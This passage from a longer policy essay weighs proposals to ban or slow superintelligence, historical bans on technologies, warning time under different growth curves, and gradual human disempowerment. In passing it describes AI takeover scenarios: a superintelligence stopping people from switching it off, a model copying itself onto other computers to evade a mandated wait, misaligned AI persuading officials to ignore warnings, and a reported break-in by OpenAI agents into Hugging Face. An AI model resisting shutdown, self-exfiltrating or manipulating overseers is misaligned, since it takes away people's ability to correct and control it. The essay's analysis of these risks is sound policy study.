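Joy also drew a lesson from the Manhattan Project. Many of its scientists had joined because they feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first, but nearly all of them kept working after Germany surrendered. He blamed the momentum of the work. If he was right, people have to agree on a stopping point before a project gets close to success.

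Kurzweil answered in *Promise and Peril* (Kurzweil, 2000) that these developments were inevitable. New technologies come from thousands of small steps, most of them harmless and useful, so nobody could give up nanotechnology as a whole without stopping progress in much of medicine and industry. He thought that only a totalitarian world government could enforce such a ban, and that research would move underground, where the least responsible people would do it. Max More likewise called Joy's ideas about relinquishment unrealistic in *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000).

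Kurzweil did accept a narrow kind of relinquishment. He supported a proposed guideline that nanotechnologists should not build machines that could copy themselves in the natural environment. For other dangers, he relied on ethical rules, oversight and defensive technology. His example was computer viruses, which copy themselves but had done far less harm than the good computers had done, because programmers kept improving their defences.

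One objection is that computer viruses rarely kill anyone, so programmers can learn from each attack. Kurzweil argued that people would respond much more vigorously to a lethal threat. That is plausible for a disease that spreads slowly, but a vigorous response doesn't help if there is no chance to recover from the first failure.

Narrow relinquishment also requires that developers be able to avoid a specific dangerous feature while keeping the rest of the technology. For nanotechnology, self-replication in the natural environment is a fairly clear example. For AI, the best candidate may be letting systems design their successors without human involvement, but AI companies already use AI for part of that work, so someone would have to decide how much of it to allow.

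### Grace on why slowing down seemed unthinkable

Grace (2022) noted in *Let's think about slowing down AI* that people who expected AI to destroy humanity hardly ever considered not building it. She argued that they held safety research and slowing AI down to very different standards. Researchers enthusiastically took on the extraordinarily ambitious goal of making a superhuman machine safe before anyone builds a dangerous one, but they dismissed slowing AI down as soon as they saw that it would be difficult.

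She replied to arguments like Vinge's with examples of valuable technologies that people had held back. American regulators, for instance, prevented human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacterium was killing about half a million people a year. This was probably a terrible decision, but it shows that economic and medical value does not make a technology unstoppable.

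Grace also thought there were options between a worldwide ban and full speed. Researchers could decline to work on the most dangerous projects, funders could support other kinds of AI, and governments could add safety requirements. Even a delay of a few years might be worthwhile. Anyone who came to believe that the technology would kill them would have a selfish reason to stop, whatever their rivals did. In the game, this corresponds to both players raising their estimates of *q*.

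Most of Grace's examples are weaker evidence about a race between countries, because a state that delays a vaccine does not usually risk domination by a neighbour that approves it. Delaying one part of AI can also lead to a faster jump later. Christiano warns that this could happen if people refuse to let AI do AI research and then suddenly change their minds. But Grace was right that slowing down was not unthinkable. Four years later, the heads of the leading AI companies were publicly asking for a slowdown, though their companies were still competing to build stronger models.

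### Three technologies that people held back

The Biological Weapons Convention is the clearest case of states agreeing to give up a whole class of weapons. The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969, before it had any agreement with its rivals, and the treaty took effect in 1975. More than 180 countries have joined.

The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme after signing, employing tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The authorities blamed bad meat, and Russia did not admit the truth until 1992. The Soviet Union hid its programme for nearly two decades. A ban on AI that failed in the same way might fail completely, because a country could gain a permanent lead in much less time.

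Most other countries also had little reason to cheat. Germs act slowly, can infect the attacker's own troops, and can't be sold to the public, so crossing alone was worth little in the game. AI companies, by contrast, make more money from each improvement.

Human reproductive cloning seemed close after the birth of Dolly the sheep in 1996. Dozens of countries have since banned it, and nobody has confirmed the birth of a cloned person, although scientists in Shanghai announced cloned monkeys in 2018. Cloning had many potential customers, so this is some evidence against the view that people always do whatever technology allows.

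But the procedure was dangerous and inefficient. Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 attempts. Human cloning also offers no competitive advantage, since a cloned child takes as long as any other to grow up and a country that makes one does not get better at making the next. A single violation would seriously wrong the child, but it would not end everybody else's ability to refuse, as a single violation with AI might.

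Nuclear weapons are a closer match because they offer an enormous military advantage. In 1963, President Kennedy feared that 15 or 20 countries might have them by 1975. Nine countries have them now, and South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them. One reason so few countries have them is that a bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and inspectors can monitor the facilities that produce these materials.

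The most advanced AI chips offer a similar opportunity. One Taiwanese company makes nearly all of them, using machines from one Dutch supplier, and large data centres are hard to hide. But if AI software becomes three times as efficient each year, as Cunningham and colleagues assumed, a system that needs 100,000 chips today would need only about 400 in five years, and inspectors would have to look for ever smaller sites. The amount of uranium needed for a bomb does not fall each year in this way. Non-proliferation also began after the first bombs were built and only limited how many countries had them, whereas a ban on superhuman AI would have to keep every country from having it.

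### Proposals to ban it

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns about the risks of powerful technologies, released a one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. Almost 65,000 people signed within weeks, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the former Trump strategist Steve Bannon and President Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice. The AI Safety Newsletter called them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety.

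The statement leaves open how governments would enforce the prohibition. Its two conditions would put the burden of proof on those who want to build superintelligence and require public support even if scientists were satisfied.

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a US bill that would prohibit the development of superintelligence. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules and a review process in place. Individuals who broke the ban could face up to 20 years in prison, similar to the penalty for illegally developing nuclear weapons. The United States would seek international agreements to prevent superintelligence anywhere in the world.

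Sen. Bernie Sanders's bill covers systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that developers could easily modify to do so. This low threshold leaves a safety margin before machines become far superior to people, but lawyers could argue that companies had already crossed it. Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that the bill had little chance in the Republican-controlled Congress, although several employees of leading AI companies supported it.

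### Proposals to slow it down

Other proposals would let AI development continue at a slower pace. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement signed by 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including the chief scientist of OpenAI and a co-founder of Anthropic, said that society might need the option to buy time but lacked the technical and political tools to do it. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools, but did not call for an immediate slowdown. It also said that companies could not simply stop by themselves because every company and country was under competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

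Dario Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September, where he wrote that companies must improve their models' abilities more slowly so that safety work could keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, outlines American legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and independent evaluators with roughly the same access as employees, and would let the government block the training or release of dangerous models.

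Its most original part is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. After training a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models. A qualified agency could make the wait much longer. Anthropic would voluntarily wait 14 days as an experiment, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). Anthropic had also postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, which Amodei called a very substantial delay because American companies in the race were rarely more than a few months apart.

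In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), the forecaster Eli Lifland estimated how much time these measures would gain. His group, the AI Futures Project, modelled a wait that began in January 2027 and applied to every improvement.

| Measure | Median delay to full automation of AI research | Median delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
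| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

By the same model, a single six-week delay in training would put off dangerous abilities by only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime. Lifland thought this was a slight underestimate. All these numbers are very uncertain, but they suggest that delaying every new AI model would put off dangerous abilities for much longer than a single delay would.

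Lifland and Amodei disagree about how much time people need to make AI safe. Amodei considers a pause "infeasible and undesirable". He does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, he expects great benefits from the technology, and he thinks careful developers can make the risks very small. He wrote that Anthropic would stop developing AI if it ever lost its belief that safe AI was possible. Lifland thinks making the risks very small will take many years, far longer than America's lead over China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, he would continue the research as slowly as possible without losing to China.

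Whether a domestic speed limit would be enough depends on how quickly researchers can learn to control superhuman AI. It might be enough if they need only months, but Lifland is right that it can't work without China if they need a decade. The history of alignment research gives little reason to expect a reliable solution within months, which favours Lifland's view, but his plan relies on an agreement that neither the US nor China has shown much sign of wanting. Amodei noted that the White House had taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, though this is only a very small step towards such an agreement.

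OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published a proposal on the same day as Amodei's outline. According to *AI leaders beg* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), Altman and Brockman want shared limits on how far AI may surpass people, with companies proving that their safeguards work before passing each level. They warned that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI, meaning one with the goals its makers intended, if it were far beyond human understanding.

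### Burnham's compact and the American objection

The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, also called that day for the G20 group of large economies, which Britain will lead in 2027, to agree a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails. People would be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers would report risks and incidents, independent experts would check developers' work, and governments would keep AI out of the wrong hands. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, says AI that could improve itself without human direction would be a "tipping point".

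*Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) reproduces an exchange in which Burnham told a parliamentary committee about a letter to him from Britain's AI Security Institute. The institute wrote that AI companies were using AI to build their next models, but that it was highly uncertain how far this would go. Burnham's proposal is thus a precaution against a critical point that may or may not be near.

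An international compact faces opposition from President Trump, and without the United States it would leave out the country with the leading AI companies. In September, Trump told the United Nations that he would resist attempts to rein in superintelligence, hours before Burnham called for global standards at the same meeting, according to Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*. Trump preferred a voluntary accord, which he and six companies signed a few days later. It covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summarized its terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

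### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, dismissed Amodei's November plan as "regulatory capture", meaning a company's attempt to shape the rules for its own benefit. In September, Sacks had told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down if they wanted to, without asking for anything in return. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he argued for disciplining AI companies through product liability, with no system of government approval. CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* reported that he also thought fears about AI were "becoming a panic".

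The suspicion is reasonable, since Anthropic already does some of what Amodei wants to make compulsory. But a company that sincerely wanted to slow down would also ask for a law that bound its competitors, because if it slowed down alone it would be left behind, as a country would. The details of the proposal are therefore better evidence of the motive than the request itself. A waiting period for models significantly more capable than earlier ones would mainly hold back whoever is ahead. Sacks's charge better fits audits and testing, which rich companies can more easily afford.

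The political communication scholar Dave Karpf distrusts the companies for a different reason. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), he agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, and said that nothing about the technology's future was inevitable, because regulation changes what companies can profit from. But he noted that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares, and concluded that the industry should not regulate itself. His argument supports stronger public rules, which Sacks opposes.

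Amodei describes Anthropic's strategy as a "race to the top", in which a successful company pushes others to copy its safety practices. Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Anthropic was still racing. He argued that leading the field also makes everyone else build superintelligence faster, which is a bad tradeoff if even the best safety practices are inadequate. He and Amodei agree that liability is useful but not enough.

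### What would come too late

Liability deters a company by making it pay after it has caused harm. It can work for a faulty medical program or a cyberattack. It protects too little against a catastrophe that would cost more than the company is worth, and not at all against one that leaves no courts.

A ban on superintelligence has to take effect before anyone builds it. Sanders and Casar's agency would supervise the destruction of any existing superintelligence, but this assumes the machine wouldn't stop people from switching it off and officials could find every copy. A model is a set of computer files, so a thief could copy it and leave the original in place. The provision could still be useful if a company built a superintelligence and kept it contained.

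Amodei's waiting period can still work after AI research becomes self-sustaining. As long as people decide which models may do research, a 90-day wait makes every round of improvement take more than 90 days, even if each new model could design its successor in a week. Delayed neutrons similarly slowed the chain reaction in Fermi's reactor enough for people to control it. The wait would stop working if a model could copy itself onto other computers and continue the research there.

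Burnham's requirement that people can step in is useful only before the point of no return. Reporting and independent checks have to come earlier, because they are meant to warn governments in time to act. A report that arrives after that point might still explain what went wrong, but people might not be able to use the explanation.

The tools requested in *Pacing the Frontier* must be ready first, because countries need reliable inspections before they can trust one another to slow down. Negotiators began discussing inspections for the Biological Weapons Convention in 1995. The United States rejected their draft in 2001, and the treaty still has no inspectors.

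## How the shape of progress affects the time left to choose

### How much warning each curve gives

Steady, exponential and hyperbolic progress can reach a threshold at almost the same date, like the three paths that get to 100 in about year 33, but they give people very different amounts of warning. Suppose people start to worry when a machine's ability reaches 50, half the level at which human affairs change drastically. They then have nearly 17 years left on the steady path, 5 years on the exponential path and about 4 months on the hyperbolic path.

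Laws and treaties take years to have an effect. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and it came into force in August 2024, but most of its rules were due to apply later. ChatGPT came out during the negotiations, so legislators had to add rules for general-purpose AI that the original proposal lacked. The table uses an assumed three years from the first proposal of a law or treaty until it has an effect.

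| | Steady | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time from 50 to 100 | 16.7 years | 5 years | 4 months |
| Ability by which work on a three-year law must begin | 91 | 66 | 10 |
| Time from 500 to 1,000 | 167 years | 5 years | 12 days |

On the hyperbolic path, legislators have to begin when ability is only a tenth of the dangerous level, 3 years before it reaches that level. They would have trouble seeing why, because ability is then rising by about 3 a year, the same as on the steady path. A forecaster who expected that speed to continue would predict another 30 years, and one who expected exponential growth would predict nearly 8.

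The last row shows the warning if the threshold is 1,000 instead of 100. A higher threshold means more warning if progress is steady, the same warning if it is exponential, and less if it is hyperbolic. Real growth could not stay hyperbolic forever, because each round of improvement takes some minimum time. Amodei's proposed wait would lengthen both that minimum and the warning, unless a single round raised ability from 50 to 100.

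Tom Davidson's forecast, discussed on Astral Codex Ten, put three years between AI that can do 20 percent of jobs and AI that can do all of them. If he was right, a law that takes three years to draft, pass and bring into effect would be just in time, provided legislators started work when AI could do 20 percent of jobs.

### Faster progress on the same curve

The speed of progress can matter as much as its shape. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord points out that AI could make AI research dangerously fast without changing the shape of the curve. If research ran ten times as fast, the steady path's warning time would shrink from nearly 17 years to 20 months, much less than the exponential path gives at normal speed.

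Ord thinks safety research, deliberation inside companies and public understanding would probably not speed up as much as AI development. Each new model might also be a bigger jump, so people would have fewer chances to learn from the harm that moderately powerful systems do. A company six months behind its rival would be behind by what used to be five years of progress, which makes it more likely that the winner takes everything. AI could help officials draft laws and test models, but elections and treaty ratifications would still take about as long as they do now.

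Yudkowsky and Soares think that if somebody builds superintelligence, the speed of progress matters little to the outcome. Speed could still affect whether anybody builds it, because slower progress leaves more time to agree on a ban. In *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, they note that our ancestors took millions of years to get halfway to the moon and two days to travel the rest. Anyone who had waited for the halfway point before responding to human intelligence would have waited far too long.

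### A point of no return before any boom

Economic growth may also be the wrong measure of how much time is left to choose. Christiano defined a slow take-off by the growth of world output. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later founded the AI Futures Project, objected in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020) that humanity might pass the point of no return before output started to grow faster. He defines this point as the day people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI, though he expects them to lose it gradually over an extended period.

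He argues that an economic boom and a point of no return would both result from better AI, but they might require different abilities and follow after different delays. To speed up the whole world economy, AI has to be cheap enough to do millions of jobs, and companies have to design new products and build factories. But a single AI that costs a million dollars a day to run could be worth the price as a political faction's secret strategist. An AI with bad goals might only have to persuade officials to ignore the few researchers warning that its safety training had failed, rather than take over a government.

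Kokotajlo's historical example is European conquest. Hernán Cortés took two years to conquer Mexico. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the world's oceans, but world economic growth did not really pick up until around 1850. Kokotajlo says the comparison is far from perfect, and that the point of no return could also come years after a boom. The example shows that world output is a poor warning sign that people are losing control, but people can notice the loss in other ways, as the Aztecs did.

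Kokotajlo would judge a take-off by the conditions people face before the point of no return, including whether smaller failures come first, many people are worried, and progress is spread over many projects instead of a few. Some of these conditions held in 2026. In July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and the company called this a "warning shot", the Los Angeles Times reported. A warning helps only if people respond to it before a larger failure.

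### How people could lose influence gradually

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control without a sudden jump in AI ability or an AI that is trying to seize power. The paper argues that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, for example by voting or boycotting a company. These systems also depend on human work and thought, so they have to keep people alive, reasonably healthy and willing to take part. AI could remove that dependence, which would also weaken people's ability to steer them.

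In the United States, about 60 percent of national income goes to workers, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the economy. Companies mostly make what people want because people earn the money to buy it. If AI did the work, less money would go to wages, and companies might earn more by supplying other AI-run businesses with chips and electricity. A firm that insisted on human oversight would lose customers to faster competitors. Students and employers would also stop investing in skills that AI seemed likely to acquire, making people even easier to replace.

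Governments need citizens as taxpayers, officials and soldiers, which gives them a reason to educate people and listen to them. Governments that live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them, and the same might be true of a government that lived on taxes from AI companies. Human police can also refuse to fire on a crowd, so rulers have to keep them at least partly on their side, which would be unnecessary with automated police.

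Culture has also needed people, so a belief that destroyed the communities that held it tended to die out with them. If AI systems wrote, chose and passed on most stories and ideas, harmful beliefs could keep spreading even as the people who held them suffered. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, suggests that this could begin with people who work with AI. Their work might reflect human values less well than work people do alone, but still win business because a person with an AI is more efficient.

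Using one system to correct another could create a new problem. If a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, citizens would come to depend on the government for their living just as it stopped depending on them for revenue. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the whole process.

They also include a simplified model in which wages rise at first and then collapse before machines can do everything. Growth could hide the loss. Suppose, as an invented example, that workers' share of all income starts at 60 percent and falls by 2 percentage points every year. The table sets initial total wages to 100.

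| Year | Workers' share of income | Total wages if the economy grows 5% a year | Total wages if the economy grows 10% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 40% | 109 | 173 |
| 20 | 20% | 88 | 224 |
| 25 | 10% | 56 | 181 |
| 30 | 0% | 0 | 0 |

With growth of 10 percent, workers who are only five years from losing all their wages still earn 81 percent more than they did at the start. Faster growth makes them richer for a while, but it also hides their declining importance for longer. On a steady path, 17 years of warning might therefore pass without a time when most people felt they had a reason to act.

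Kulveit and colleagues think people might stay prosperous and lose only their influence, much like Raz's man in the pit but more comfortable. In the worse outcome they describe, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until many people can't afford necessities.

### Who would still hold power

Davidson raised several objections in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which he called very rough notes. He argued that if machines did all the work, the income would go to the people who owned them. Governments could also tax anything that AI systems earned for themselves. Most people might lose power, but shareholders, executives and officials would gain it. Davidson saw little reason for everyone to lose power unless AI was misaligned. He guessed that everyone losing power without misalignment was about a tenth as likely as either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe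 caused by misaligned AI.

One reply is that ownership does not guarantee lasting power. Kulveit and colleagues mention the English landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. Formal authority can also outlast real control. British monarchs still approve every Act of Parliament, but none has refused since 1708. The second example partly supports Davidson, though, because the monarchs lost much of their power through highly visible events, a civil war and a revolution.

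Davidson also doubted that the few dozen people who run the leading governments and AI companies would let themselves be pushed aside. He argued that truthful AI advisers would warn them, and that such a small group should be able to agree to stop. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to prevent such an agreement, since anyone who holds back will lose ground. Davidson answers that these leaders would face one another repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier than in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma.

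He is probably right that a small elite could keep control more easily than everyone else could. This would do little for the rest of humanity, who could no longer opt out whether or not the elite kept control. The main difference is that if the elite did keep control, somebody could still change course.

He also objects that handing decisions to AI might be good, since people are often selfish and badly informed, and an AI that truly shared their goals could decide better. This is a serious objection, but its strength depends largely on whether people could take the decisions back. A client can dismiss a lawyer, but if humanity handed over power permanently, it would have to be right about the AI's goals the first time.

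Davidson's most important objection about timing is that people can respond to a gradual problem as it develops, when they will understand it better and have powerful AI to help. Researchers in CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* (2026) say people should prepare now. Kulveit and colleagues explain that waiting could fail because the process weakens the votes, strikes and protests that people would use to correct it. Waiting makes sense for expensive measures such as restricting AI across whole industries, but it makes less sense for measuring human influence, because researchers can't detect a later decline unless they know the starting level.

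### Whether people would resist

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, expects people to resist losing influence and objects that stories of gradual disempowerment treat them as onlookers. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly to limit the use of AI. Jedlička argues that Kulveit and colleagues include the feedback that would speed up the loss of influence but leave out the feedback that would slow it down.

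He also thinks that if enough people expect a technological singularity, their reaction could transform politics and redirect AI development before one arrives. He calls this a "social singularity" and thinks it might even prevent the technological one. The campaigns of 2025 and 2026 to ban superintelligence or slow AI down are early signs of such a reaction, although they have not yet redirected AI development.

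Jedlička acknowledges that the machine-breakers had little lasting effect and that a failed revolt can strengthen those in power. Strikes and tax revolts hurt employers and governments that depend on people's work and taxes. People therefore have the most power to resist while AI still depends on them, which is also when they have the least reason to feel threatened.

### Whether anyone would notice

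Kelly argued on The Technium that people cannot perceive this kind of transition from within. He imagined cavemen chatting round a fire 100,000 years ago, when one suddenly exclaims that they are talking. He used the story to argue that language developed so smoothly that the people acquiring it noticed no break. He expected life over the next hundred years to seem ordinary too, until people slowly recognised that the rules had changed.

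The story does not quite support him, because one of the cavemen does notice, though he can't convince the others. People can detect a transition from within if they know what to measure, as Fermi's team did when their reactor became critical. With AI, the harder problem may be agreeing on what the measurements mean.

Changes in people's own values are especially hard to detect. *Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that people know when they have lost a job or a vote, but if AI gradually changes what they care about, they experience the change only as wanting something different. They would then have no reason to complain, boycott a product or vote for change. This is plausible, but the same is true of changes that most people now welcome, such as the spread of religious tolerance. Contentment is therefore poor evidence of whether people have kept or lost control.

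Governments may overlook slow changes because they are busy with emergencies. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a future in which officials rescue each industry that visibly collapses while people's role in the economy shrinks. In that future, elections continue, but elected officials mostly approve what machines recommend.

Some people think the decisive moment has already passed. On 10 June 2025, Altman wrote in *The Gentle Singularity*, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." He added that so far it was much less weird than it seemed it should be. *Past the event horizon?* (Kahn, 2025) reports that people hotly debated the claim on social media. Nothing that crosses a black hole's event horizon can return, but a traveller could cross the horizon of a very large black hole without feeling anything unusual.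 If Altman meant the comparison literally, he was claiming that we had passed a point of no return without anyone feeling it.

His later actions suggest that he didn't. The shared limits he and Brockman proposed in November 2026 would be pointless if nobody could still affect the outcome. Kahn took the event horizon to be the point when AI begins to improve itself, and people could still be in control after that. But such statements can do harm even if they are wrong. Jedlička gives the example of a healthy bank that fails because its customers believe it will and withdraw their money. Similarly, people who believe they can no longer refuse AI may stop trying.

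### Signs that people can still turn back

According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), disempowerment is permanent only if people have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way of ever restoring it. A society in which people have little influence today may therefore still be able to recover.

To track the first condition, Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring what share of the economy goes to human labour and to AI, how many major business decisions AI makes, how much money it spends without supervision, and how much popular culture people still create. They also suggest tracking how complicated laws are, as a rough guide to whether citizens can understand them. Researchers could use these figures to tell whether human influence was falling, but not whether people could get it back. Kulveit and colleagues list the location of the tipping points as a question for future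 research.

The most direct way to find out whether a decision can be reversed is to try reversing it. A hospital, a bank or a power company could run without AI for a few days each year and record what went wrong. If restoring normal service took longer every time, the organisation would be losing its ability to go back to working without AI, even if its customers were happy. The US Naval Academy did something similar when it resumed teaching navigation by the stars in 2015, partly because an enemy might disable satellite navigation. It could do so because some people still knew how to teach it.

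These tests would also show how much warning a country needs. Suppose a country needed two years to switch its hospitals and power grid to running without AI. If it waited until AI's ability reached 50, it would have enough time on the steady and exponential paths but not on the hyperbolic one. If its dependence on AI grew until the switch took six years, the exponential path would no longer leave enough time either.

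It would be a good sign if officials sometimes overruled an AI's advice and their decisions stood, or if a newly elected government could change what the state's AI systems did. It would be a bad sign if the only way to check an AI was to trust another one from the same company. Anthropic's six-week postponement shows that a leading company can still delay its own training. No government has yet tested whether it could make all the leading companies in its country stop at once, or how long that would take.
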